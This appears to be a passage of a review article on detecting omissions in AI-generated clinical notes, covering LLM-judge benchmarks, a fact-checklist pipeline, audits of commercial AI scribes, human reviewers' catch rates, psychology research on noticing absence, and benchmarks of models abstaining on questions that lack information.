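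Fox and colleagues work for Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI systems, and the methods that did best in the study are their own. They have released the benchmark, the prompts and nearly all the judges' answers, so others can check the results.

### Making notes with a known gap

To score a model on finding omissions, a tester has to know what each note leaves out. The clinicians' reference notes in public collections of practice consultations may be a poor answer key, because they seem to omit facts themselves. Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 of these notes with their transcripts, using one collection of British consultations with actors as patients and one of simulated American visits. The model found material discrepancies in all 98 notes, averaging 10.7 per note in the British set and 7.1 in the American one. Missing facts were the most common kind of discrepancy.

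The auditing model applied a strict standard, and the British notes are short by design, so many of these discrepancies might not matter to a doctor. But even a few real gaps would make the answer key unreliable. If a reference note omits an allergy, a new note that also omits it will look complete.

Fox and colleagues therefore built their key from the transcripts, mostly with language models:

1. One model reads only the transcript and lists the facts that a complete note should contain, with a supporting quote for each.
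2. Three more model calls look for unsupported facts, trivia and gaps in the list.
3. A model repairs the clinician's note so that it contains the important facts. This becomes the clean note.
4. A model or a program makes a copy of the clean note and removes, adds or alters one fact.
5. Other models check that nothing else changed and that the copy still reads naturally.

Removing a fact was harder than it sounds, because notes repeat themselves. Almost a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact, 55 of 126 attempts failed the final check, mostly because something of the fact survived or the note no longer read naturally. They also made partial removals on purpose, and labelled each pair by how much was left:

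| Difference from the clean note | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Fact completely gone | 150 |
| A fragment of the fact survives | 86 |
| Main statement gone, but the note restates the fact elsewhere | 57 |
| Something added | 95 |
| Something altered | 107 |

These add up to 495 of the 500 released pairs. The count excludes the other five because the team's prompt-writing software had already used the consultations behind them.

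Each missing fact also has a severity grade. An omitted drug allergy is critical, for example, while an omitted occupation is usually only "supporting". Without written guidance, two leading models grading the same details agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66. Deciding which omissions matter is evidently a large part of the task. The benchmark's standard is stricter than most doctors would apply, since a concise note can reasonably leave out some of the facts on the list.

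### Scoring with and without a clean copy

For the first score, the judge rates the flawed note and its clean twin separately, and the tester sees which one it rated lower. A tie counts as half:

$$\text{paired score} = \frac{\text{pairs ordered correctly} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{ties}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A judge that can't tell the notes apart scores 0.5. One judge rated the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same rating in 63%. Ties count as half, so it scored 0.27 + 0.315 = 0.585, with more than half of that coming from ties.

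A clinic doesn't have a flawless version of each note for comparison, so the second score uses single notes. It reports the share of flawed notes that the judge flags, along with the judge's false-alarm rate. Detection counts as usable only if the false-alarm rate is 10% or lower.

### One open question about the whole note

The main experiment varied three things. The judge checked either only that the transcript supported everything in the note, or also that the note left out nothing important. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and it answered either once or eight times, with the eight answers averaged. All eight combinations used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without reasoning tokens and with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer.

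| Told to check | Answer | Times asked | Paired score, commission errors | Paired score, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
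| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judges did well on commission errors, with paired scores from 0.79 to 0.94, but poorly on omissions, with scores from 0.50 to 0.63. None of the judges was usable on single notes.

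The first four rows are a slightly unfair test, though. The transcript can support everything in a note that leaves out an allergy, so a judge told to check only for support should score about 0.5 on omissions. The last four rows are the relevant ones, with scores of 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions and 0.79 to 0.94 on commission errors. The best design scored somewhat higher on omissions when the missing fact was critical, but still only 0.68.

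The commission pairs all came from an earlier version of the benchmark, while most of the omission pairs were new. Dropping the older omission pairs widened the gap slightly, which is reassuring, but the older commission errors may still have been unusually easy. The best design also scored 0.83 on a separate set of medical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors. Fox and colleagues had no independent set of omissions for a similar check.

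Other results are mostly similar. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Dahlberg and colleagues in which a clinical judge reacted about half as strongly to deletions as to changes, in three languages. They also cite one contrary result. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, 2026) examines replies from mental-health chatbots. Fox and colleagues attribute the difference to the task and to the use of F1 scores, which depend on how common omissions are.

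Hussain reports that leading LLM judges were right only 52% of the time on counselling data. The paper instead proposes training simple classifiers on features chosen with the help of experts. These also scored lower on omissions (0.59 to 0.64) than on hallucinations, or made-up content (0.72 and 0.85).

### Rewording, voting and automatic prompt-writing

The table covers three possible remedies: asking about completeness, asking for a score and asking eight times. Each raised the paired score on omissions by around 0.04 or 0.05 on average, but none made single-note detection usable. Asking for a yes-or-no answer about completeness mostly produced more flags, both correct and false, including on about a third of the clean notes.

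The prompt for Composo's own commercial judge included an instruction that omissions are not errors. Deleting it didn't help, but adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at 12.1%. Fox and colleagues count this as a failure because the false-alarm rate is above their 10% limit. It is still a real improvement from one added instruction, and the rate is only about two points over the limit.

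They also tried GEPA, a program that improves prompts by trial and error. It runs a prompt on some examples, has a second model read descriptions of the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps rewrites that do better. In the main search, GEPA used 45 consultations to improve the prompts and another 20 to choose the best one. On those 20, its prompt for judging whole notes scored 7.3 points higher than the original on the paired score. On 47 consultations not used in the search, the gain was 0.4 points, far less than the usual variation between runs.

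An earlier search produced a prompt that tells the judge to identify the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. At first, it did no better than the other prompts. But the judge ran without reasoning tokens for every candidate prompt and could reply only with a short structured answer, so it had no room to work through the facts as instructed.

### Reasoning tokens and a second model

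Fox and colleagues later gave several prompts a high reasoning setting and up to 12,000 tokens. These are the paired scores on 131 omissions from the 47 unseen consultations:

| Prompt | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question about support and completeness, scored | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| Hand-written omission prompt with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Evolved prompt, which says to list facts first | 0.546 | 0.669 |

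Reasoning raised the scores on omissions considerably with two of the three prompts. It also raised the scores on commission errors, so the gap between the two remained.

The plain question did as well as the evolved prompt once the judge could reason. This casts doubt on whether the evolved prompt worked because it told the judge to list facts. Perhaps a judge that can reason makes a similar list without being told to.

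Changing the model made an even bigger difference on single notes. Fox and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the plain scored question once. Its paired scores were 0.96 on commission errors and 0.68 on omissions, so the asymmetry remained. But it flagged 19.9% of notes with an omission and only 2.1% of clean ones, which meets the study's standard for usable detection.

With a more sensitive threshold that flagged any note scoring below 10, Gemini detected 44.9% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 9.6%. No method that used GPT-5.4 as the judge detected that many within the 10% false-alarm limit. Fox and colleagues report the 44.9% figure only in an appendix and warn that the threshold may not suit other notes. That warning also applies to the evolved prompt, which uses the same threshold.

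Gemini can't run with reasoning switched off, so it is unclear how much of its advantage came from the model and how much from a little reasoning. Either way, the finding that a single open question produces no usable detection applies to GPT-5.4 without reasoning, not to LLM judges in general.

### Listing the facts first

The other thing that helped was replacing the open question with many closed ones. Fox and colleagues built a pipeline, or fixed series of model calls, that works like this:

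1. A model lists the medically important facts in the transcript, about 39 on average, without seeing the note.
2. A second model drops weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. A third model reads the note and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. The second model looks again for the absent facts, and must quote the note if it claims to have found one.
5. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

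*Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023) had already introduced MED-OMIT, a measure that identifies the facts a medical summary leaves out and weights each by its importance. The paper reported that the results matched the views of medical experts. Fox and colleagues call MED-OMIT the direct ancestor of their method. Their main additions are using the list of omitted facts to flag individual notes and measuring the false alarms.

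The last step in the pipeline, the rule about critical facts, detected 20.6% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Averaging the same marks over all the facts and flagging notes with a low average detected 7.6% at that false-alarm rate, because a single missing fact hardly changes an average over 38 facts. Clean notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission averaged 0.929.

On the full benchmark, the pipeline detected 24.6% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. The evolved prompt, with reasoning, detected 36.9% with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. It works as a detector because the judge gave most clean notes 10 out of 10, so any lower score could count as a flag.

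Fox and colleagues worked out the pipeline's rule from results they already had, and took the evolved prompt's threshold from its first run. Both rules then held up reasonably well on further notes from the same benchmark.

### What this means for 1,000 notes

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes, and 300 of them have one omission like those in the benchmark. Here is what the two methods would do, along with the last design in the earlier table, which had the highest paired score on omissions:

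| Method | Omissions flagged | Omissions missed | Complete notes flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-question design | 25 | 275 | 46 | 35% |
| Pipeline | 74 | 226 | 19 | 80% |
| Evolved prompt with reasoning | 111 | 189 | 43 | 72% |

Flagging notes at random would be right 30% of the time, so the open question does little better than chance. The other two methods produce flags worth reading, but a note that they don't flag may still have an omission. Of the 907 notes that the pipeline doesn't flag, 226 (25%) have one, compared with 30% of all notes.

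A flag from the pipeline includes the missing fact, such as an allergy to an antibiotic, so a doctor can check it in seconds. Fox and colleagues say a flag from the evolved prompt is only a number, so the doctor has to reread the whole note. But the prompt they print also includes an instruction for the judge to list what is missing and how serious it is. If those lists are accurate, the evolved prompt may be more useful than Fox and colleagues suggest.

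The reported cost of the evolved prompt, \$0.046 per note, is about a tenth of the pipeline's \$0.45, but it covers only one call. The detection rate of 36.9% and false-alarm rate of 6.2% come from a majority vote over three calls, which together cost about \$0.14, just under a third of the pipeline's price. Single runs detected slightly more omissions, 38.6% to 41.0%, with false-alarm rates between 6.2% and 9.8%.

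The pipeline's low false-alarm rate depends on what its second model considers critical. A physician on the team graded ten of the facts behind its flags without seeing the model's grades, and rated only one as critical. After reading the model's reasons, the physician accepted six as critical and considered all ten important enough to include in the note. Flagging missing supporting facts as well would raise detection to 59.0%, but the pipeline would also flag 35.7% of clean notes.

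### Is it the list or the closed questions?

The pipeline differs from an ordinary judge in two main ways. It has a list of facts, and it gives a separate answer for each. To separate the two, Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but still asked for one score for the whole note. They compared it with a simpler pipeline that marks each fact only as present or absent, and whose checking step used no reasoning. These are the paired scores for omissions in the unseen consultations:

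| Design | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, no list | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| Open question, with the list | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| A separate answer for each fact | 0.786 | not tested |

Without reasoning, the list accounts for 0.064 of the total gain of 0.216, or about 30%, and the separate answers account for the rest. These shares are rough, because the result with the list comes from a single run and the judge's scores without the list ranged from 0.508 to 0.603. But even with both the list and high reasoning, the open question scored well below the separate answers.

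The contents of the list also matter. Splitting the judgement into general criteria, each still an open question about the whole note, gave a paired score of 0.568 on the full benchmark. A checklist of about 25 items drawn from the transcript gave 0.647. Extracting about 62 facts and calculating the share present in the note gave 0.817. However, this last method was useless under its standard flagging rule, which flagged any note that lacked a fact, because 98.7% of clean notes lacked at least one.

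The word-list experiment by Chen and colleagues helps explain why separate answers work better. They repeated it with numbers and properties such as divisibility by three. The models' F1 scores were 0.94 to 1.00 when they judged one number at a time, but 0.66 to 0.79 when they wrote out the whole set.

An open question about completeness requires something similar, since the judge has to go through the possible gaps on its own and decide when to stop. The pipeline doesn't avoid this entirely, because its first step also writes a list. But that step uses the transcript, and Fox and colleagues ran it on a strong model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with some reasoning.

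The pipeline was worse than an ordinary judge at spotting commission errors, with a paired score of 0.66 on the full benchmark. This makes sense, since an invented symptom doesn't remove any fact from the list. The evolved prompt scored 0.98. Anyone using the pipeline would need a second judge to look for false statements. *CARE* (2026), a system for checking medical summaries, has separate detectors for omissions and hallucinations, and flags individual sentences for a person to review.

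### Did the benchmark favour the pipeline?

The pipeline has an obvious advantage on this benchmark because its method can nearly reproduce the answer key. Building the benchmark involved listing facts from each transcript and removing one from the note. The pipeline also lists facts from the transcript, then looks for one that is missing from the note. Claude Opus 5 wrote the lists for both.

Fox and colleagues reply to this objection that the method with 62 facts had its own prompts and used GPT-5.4 to write the list, yet scored 0.801 on the unseen consultations, slightly above the simpler pipeline's 0.786. The gain therefore doesn't depend on one model recognising its own list. In a separate check on 27 consultations, the process used to build the key found 646 of the 650 facts that the consultations' writers had written down, so the lists aren't peculiar to the model either.

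The third reply is weaker. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best open-question judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. But the physician was on the team and had helped design the test. The physician also had to decide whether a particular fact was in the note, which is the same question the pipeline answers. On two of the ten notes, the other judge's verdict may have been based on a different error.

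This does not fully answer the objection, because every omission in the benchmark started as an item on a list. A list suits a missing dose or allergy very well, but it may be less suited to a note that contains every fact without explaining why the doctor chose one treatment over another.

Results on real notes are therefore valuable. Fox and colleagues ran three judges on 261 notes from their companion audit of commercial scribes. The audit had verified an omission in 87 of these notes and found nothing wrong in the other 174.

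| Judge, with its benchmark threshold | Notes with a verified omission flagged | Other notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-question design | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Evolved prompt with reasoning, one run | 85.1% | 44.2% |

On real notes, detection rose, but the false-alarm rates of the pipeline and the evolved prompt also rose to far above 10%. Real notes are less complete than the benchmark's clean notes, and the pipeline marked about twice as many facts as absent per note. Some of the alarms counted as false are probably real omissions that the audit missed.

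With a stricter threshold, the evolved prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of those without. This is a modest improvement over the open question, and the figures somewhat overstate it because Fox and colleagues chose the threshold using the same notes.

The pipeline's flags were more encouraging. It flagged 45 notes with a verified omission, and in 34 of them a flag seemed to name the same omission as the audit, judging by the overlap in wording. The audit found these omissions by a different process, so the match can't be a product of how the benchmark was built. But the same company carried out the audit, which also relied on language models.

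### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Both methods failed on the 57 notes that were missing the main statement of a fact but restated the fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of them, and the evolved prompt flagged four (7.0%), which is about its false-alarm rate. Without these notes, detection would be 30.5% for the pipeline and 44.1% for the evolved prompt.

It's debatable whether these are omissions. If an allergy is missing from the allergy list but appears in the treatment plan, a judge that checks the whole note is right to mark it present. But a doctor in a hurry may read only the allergy list. In 90% of these pairs in the full set, the remaining statement was under a different heading from the one removed.

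Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section of a note separately, so that the judge looks for the allergy under the heading where it belongs. They haven't tested this. It would probably work best for notes with a standard layout, and it could cause more false alarms, because doctors don't all put the same fact in the same place.

### When there is no transcript

All of these methods need a transcript to supply the list. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on answers from medical chatbots, which is a harder problem because the judge gets only the patient's question and the chatbot's answer. The judge needs enough medical knowledge to recognise what a safe answer would have included.

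The answers came from two collections. In MedExpert, clinicians had marked the omissions in 540 answers, 34% of which were incomplete. The second collection had 1,281 conversations from HealthBench, for which clinicians had written lists of what a good answer should contain. GPT-4.1 judged how many of those points each answer covered, so the "clinician" verdicts in this set depend partly on a model's judgment. By that standard, 77% of the answers were incomplete.

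The judges were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the medical model OpenBioLLM-70B and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. DeLucia and colleagues measured them by AUC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen incomplete answer below a randomly chosen complete one, with ties counted as half. Guessing would score 0.5. Apart from one special case, the results ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. To find 90% of the incomplete answers with these judges, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers. The medical model did no better than the general ones.

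Adding examples and an instruction to look for gaps made the judges flag many more answers. On HealthBench, Llama's F1 score with the simplest rating scale rose from 0.07 to 0.61. DeLucia and colleagues say that this only moved the threshold for flagging an answer and left AUC flat. Across the six HealthBench comparisons, AUC rose by less than 0.02 on average, though Llama's rose from 0.53 to 0.63 and GPT-5 Mini's fell from 0.64 to 0.58.

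Fox and colleagues cite this study as independent support, and it does support their finding about open questions. But they don't discuss its test of a version of listing and checking. For each MedExpert question, a model wrote a checklist of what a complete answer should contain, and a judge then marked each item as met or not. The AUC was 0.50 or 0.51 for all three models. GPT-5 Mini found every incomplete answer, but it must have flagged nearly every answer, because only 34% of those it flagged were incomplete, the same share as in the whole collection.

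In the special case of HealthBench, the judges used the clinicians' checklists and reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93. DeLucia and colleagues rightly exclude these results as circular, because GPT-4.1 had used the same checklists to produce the verdicts that counted as correct. The scores do show that different models largely agree on whether an answer covers the points on a given list.

The two studies suggest that models can check a note against a list reasonably well, and that the difficulty is in getting the right list. A transcript supplies most of that list. Without a transcript, the model has to work out what belongs on the list, and the models in this study weren't good at that. Stronger models were available in 2026 and might write better checklists.

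Even when a judge and the clinicians both rated an answer incomplete, they often identified different omissions. DeLucia and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini to compare the judges' and clinicians' reasons, which matched fully in about a quarter of these cases and were entirely different in 30%. For a question about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's reason was a missing list of symptoms and conditions that would make exercise unsafe. A program that rewrote the answer based on the judge's reason would have left out the clinician's warning.

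## Omissions in deployed systems and in human review

Experiments with planted omissions measure how well a reviewer finds gaps, but they don't show how often real products leave them. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) counted the failures of three commercial AI scribes, which they call A, B and C. That audit supplied the 261 real notes for their test of LLM judges.

Scribe C covered 142 consultations, and Scribes A and B covered the same 141 of them. British doctors had recorded 57 of the 142 with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and the team wrote the other 40. Scribe A produced two notes per consultation, in different formats, so there were 565 notes in total.

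Of these notes, 177 (31.3%) had at least one verified failure. Some of the failures might not have happened in a clinic, where a scribe often has the patient's record. These scribes had no record, and they sometimes made up a patient's name or sex when the recording didn't establish it. One note gives the patient's name as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. The scribes also turned words like "yesterday" into calendar dates. Excluding these two kinds of failure lowers the rate to 24.8%.

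### How the team verified the failures

Language models did nearly all the checking:

1. Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times. Eleven passes each looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and the twelfth looked for anything else. This produced 13,678 possible errors.
2. The same model discarded those it considered unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each compared every remaining candidate with the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to reject it if they could defend doing so at all.
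4. When the two disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

About one in ten candidates survived, 618 in all. Because several passes could find the same error, Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. These duplicates don't affect the 31.3% figure, which is a share of notes.

A physician on the team and an independent clinician then checked separate samples without knowing what the models had decided. They upheld 32 of 33 verified failures, but they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. They therefore accepted 45 of 46 items, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may tend to agree when shown a possible error. If the clinicians were right, the models had rejected some real errors that the models themselves rated as important.

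The result also depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. For 115 of the notes, the team had Claude Opus 5 review the candidates again and keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of these notes with a failure was 27.8% under the original procedure and 96.5% under the lenient one. So the 31.3% is best read as the share of notes with an error that survives a hostile review.

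### Why so few of the failures were omissions

Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified failures, a smaller share than wrong statements (33.5%) or additions (29.3%). Some omissions were serious. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but Scribe A's note included the advice that followed and left out the diagnosis.

The strict review probably removed many real omissions. It accepted 24.6% of the candidates from the pass for invented content, but only 6.1% of those from the pass for missing facts. A reviewer can settle whether a scribe invented something by searching the transcript, whereas calling something an omission also means deciding that the fact belonged in the note. GPT-5.5 later went back over 40 rejected omissions and sorted them by the reason for rejection:

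| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The fact wasn't important enough | 42.5% |
| This kind of note didn't need it | 22.5% |
| The note stated it somewhere else | 25.0% |
| No good reason, so the rejection was a mistake | 7.5% |
| The fact was never in the transcript | 2.5% |

The quarter that the note stated elsewhere are the most debatable, as they were in the team's test of LLM judges.

The strict review procedure explains the low number of omissions better than it explains their low share. In the 115 notes the team reviewed twice, accepted omissions rose from about 32 under the strict procedure to about 288 under the lenient one. But other errors rose nearly as fast, so omissions' share of all accepted errors rose only from 23.9% to 28.2%. Even before any review, omissions made up 31.1% of the candidate errors in those notes.

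The search may have favoured errors other than omissions. Only one of the eleven targeted passes looked for missing facts, while most of the others looked for wrong or invented statements. The same invented examination could be found in several passes and counted each time.

### Audits by people

In three audits by human reviewers, most of the errors were omissions. For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025), Biro, Handley and colleagues turned 11 real clinic visits into scripts. Medical residents and researchers read the scripts aloud to two commercial AI scribes, and the residents checked the 44 resulting draft notes for errors. Omissions accounted for 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

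*Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) tested ChatGPT-4 on writing standard clinical notes from the transcripts of 14 simulated visits. Two clinical experts had listed what each note should contain. Omissions made up 86.3% of the errors. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five scribes and found that omissions made up 76.3% of their errors. Both studies used the same 14 visits and the same experts' lists, so their results aren't fully independent.

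Checking a note against a list of facts finds omissions more readily than invented content, as it did in the pipeline for LLM judges. This may partly explain why omissions dominate in these two audits.

Note length also matters, but longer notes don't always omit less. The free scribe in Anderson and colleagues' test wrote notes of 271 words on average and left out 34% of the listed facts. The four commercial scribes wrote 446 to 516 words and left out between 13% and 19%, but among these four, the scribe with the shortest notes left out the least.

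Nine of the 13 errors that could have caused severe harm or death involved an omission, and two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

Omissions don't always make up most of a system's errors. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used a camera as well as a microphone to record patients' medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, and ten of those errors were omissions. A camera can capture a drug name that nobody reads aloud. A medication history also covers a fairly fixed set of details, such as the drug, strength and dose, so there is less doubt about what belongs in it.

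### What counts as an omission

The audits also used different definitions:

| Audit | What counts as an omission |
|---|---|
| *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a British audit of seven scribes | A clinical detail from the consultation that isn't in the summary |
| Kernberg and colleagues, Anderson and colleagues | A fact on the experts' list that isn't in the note |
| Biro and colleagues | "Key information" that the note leaves out |
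| Fox and colleagues | An important fact that appears nowhere in the note, if the claim survives a hostile review |

Suppose a patient with a cough tells the doctor that she has no fever and is allergic to penicillin. The note doesn't mention fever, and it gives the allergy only in the treatment plan. A reviewer who compares the note with the transcript will count the missing statement about fever as an omission. A reviewer who expects allergies under their own heading will count the allergy as one. The doctor may think the note is fine, since a concise note doesn't need to include everything the patient said.

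Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians whether each AI-drafted note omitted anything they would have included if they had written it themselves. During a two-month pilot at a Californian health system, the physicians rated 356 notes from their own visits. They reported omissions in 64 notes (18%) and made-up content in 41 (11.5%). They considered most of the omissions minor. Only 7 of the 64 got one of the two highest ratings for potential harm, compared with 9 of the 41 cases of made-up content.

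By the same measure, the share of notes with omissions was 15.4% in Fox and colleagues' census. The two figures are close, but that may be a coincidence. Taylor's physicians judged the notes from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they couldn't report an omitted fact that they had also forgotten.

None of these audits compares the scribes' notes with notes that doctors wrote for the same visits, so they can't show that AI scribes leave out more than doctors do. The clinicians' reference notes that Fox and colleagues checked for their benchmark also seemed to omit a lot.

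### Do doctors overlook omissions more than other errors?

Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions may be the hardest errors for a clinician to spot, because noticing one depends on remembering the visit. Anderson and colleagues argue much the same. This sounds right, but neither audit tested it.

A separate 2025 study led by Biro provides some evidence against it. Physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught omissions and objective errors at roughly the same rate, about a quarter to a third of each.

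LLM judges catch additions and alterations much more often than omissions. In Fox and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 90.9% of the notes with something added or altered but only 19.9% of those with an omission. The physicians did slightly better than Gemini on omissions and far worse on the other errors. If this also held when both reviewed the same material, the models' asymmetry would come mostly from being unusually good at spotting false statements, and less from being unusually bad at spotting omissions.

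The comparison is rough, since a message to a patient is a different task from a clinical note. Equal catch rates also don't prove that the two kinds of error are equally hard to notice. Physicians who skim a draft will miss most errors of every kind, and a difference might appear only when they read carefully. Objective errors can also be hard to spot, since a wrong test date can look as plausible as the right one until someone checks the record.

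Fox and colleagues also collected other results, which show that human reviewers miss many omissions too. In the study that introduced *CARE*, clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions when they had the source document beside them. In another study, twelve radiologists looked for missing words that a reader could detect from the text alone, and each caught between 42% and 92% of them. These figures come without false-alarm rates. They also come without a catch rate for false statements on the same texts, so they don't show whether people have more trouble with omissions than with false statements.

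### Absence is hard for pigeons and people too

For decades, psychologists have found large differences between how well people and animals find something present and how well they notice something absent, so such a difference isn't peculiar to language models. Fu and colleagues, however, call the weakness they found an "LLM-specific cognitive bias", reasoning that models do superhumanly well on needle tests and badly on a very similar task with omissions.

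The feature-positive effect is one example. In the classic experiment, pigeons saw a lit key that sometimes had a black dot on it. Pecking brought food only when the dot was present for one group, and only when it was absent for the other. The dot was equally informative to both groups, but the birds that had to respond to its presence learned the rule much better. The effect also appeared when food arrived whether or not the birds pecked, and it occurs in people too.

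The pigeon results bear on the argument that missing lines and extra lines are logically the same problem when both versions of a document are in view. The pigeons' two tasks were also logically the same, with the labels swapped, but one was much harder. So a model could have real trouble with omissions even though a program would handle both tasks identically. The label-swapping experiment could show whether current models do, but nobody seems to have run it on AbsenceBench.

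Search asymmetry is a similar effect in human vision. People look for one odd shape in a display:

| Target | Other shapes | Effect of adding more shapes |
|---|---|---|
| A circle with a line through it | Plain circles | Search takes no longer |
| A plain circle | Circles with a line through them | Search time rises in a straight line |

The two displays contain the same shapes in opposite roles. The circle with a line stands out at once, but people seem to look for the plain one by checking shapes one at a time and stopping when they find it. Among $n$ shapes, that takes an average of

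$$\frac{n+1}{2}$$

checks if the target is there, and $n$ checks if it isn't. With 12 shapes, finding the plain circle takes 6.5 checks on average, while being sure that there isn't one takes all 12. A doctor who wants to confirm that a note is complete has a similar problem, since only a full check will do.

The usual explanation of search asymmetry closely resembles Fu and colleagues' idea that a deleted line of text leaves no key for attention to find. According to this explanation, the visual system has a separate map for each simple feature, such as a line at a certain angle. A line produces activity in its map wherever it appears, which is enough to reveal the target, but a missing line produces no activity.

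The resemblance doesn't show that people and models fail for the same reason. Search asymmetry is mainly a difference in speed, and a person who takes longer will usually still find the plain circle. AbsenceBench measures accuracy, which improved little when the early-2025 models used thousands of reasoning tokens. The psychology experiments also use simple shapes and cues, so they are closer to spotting surface omissions than to working out what a doctor's note should have said.

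### Testing people and models on the same notes

No published study seems to have asked people and models to find the same omissions and the same false statements. AbsenceBench has no human scores, and Fox and colleagues didn't run a human baseline on their benchmark. The evidence therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that models fail for completely different reasons than people do.

Fox and colleagues' benchmark would be a good source of material, because they have released it and it contains both omissions and false statements. Clinicians who had never seen the material would each get a transcript and one note, which might have an omission, a false statement or no error. The notes without errors would provide the false-alarm rate. Giving some clinicians two minutes per note and others unlimited time would show whether skimming hides a difference in how often they catch each kind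 of error.

The study wouldn't have to be very large. If clinicians caught about 30% of each kind of error in 150 notes with an omission and 150 with a false statement, the margin of error on the difference would be about ten percentage points, far smaller than Gemini's 71-point difference. A similar gap among clinicians with unlimited time would mean the asymmetry is not specific to language models, while equal detection rates would make the case for a difference between people and models much stronger than it is now.

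## Tests that do not say what to look for

AbsenceBench tells the model that lines are missing, and the instructions for an LLM judge at least tell it to check the note. People who leave something out of a request usually don't realise it, so they can't tell the model to look for it. For example, someone who asks a model to scale up a bread recipe for four loaves won't mention that the salt is missing.

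### Questions that lack the information to answer them

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain when they should. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give the dog. The chatbot should ask what the dog weighs. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright.

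Many of these questions have nothing missing. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. Only two of the benchmark's six categories contain questions that lack a necessary detail, either in the background or in the question itself. In three maths and science sets, Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question, which made the gap very obvious. For example, a problem about a runner becomes only "How many total meters does he run a week?"

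A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each response abstains. Asking for clarification or pointing out what makes the question unanswerable counts as abstaining. The judge matched the human labels on about 88% of a sample. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstains. Precision was also generally high, so the models did not get their scores by abstaining on everything.

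Recall ranged from almost perfect on one dataset to almost zero on a set of medical questions, and larger Llama models did no better than smaller ones. In the best-known result, two models trained to reason, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They abstained less even in maths and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on.

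Two pairs of models are a small sample, and the tester gave both pairs a fixed reasoning budget, then forced them to answer. A tight budget probably isn't the explanation, though. When s1.1 could reason for longer, it answered more questions correctly, but it abstained about as often on one set of unanswerable maths problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

### One missing number

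Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, used subtler gaps. Let $\mathcal{F}(P,Q)$ be the set of answers to question $Q$ that follow from the premises $P$. Removing a premise $P_i$ creates a missing-premise problem if

$$|\mathcal{F}(P,Q)| = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad |\mathcal{F}(P \setminus \{P_i\},Q)| \neq 1$$

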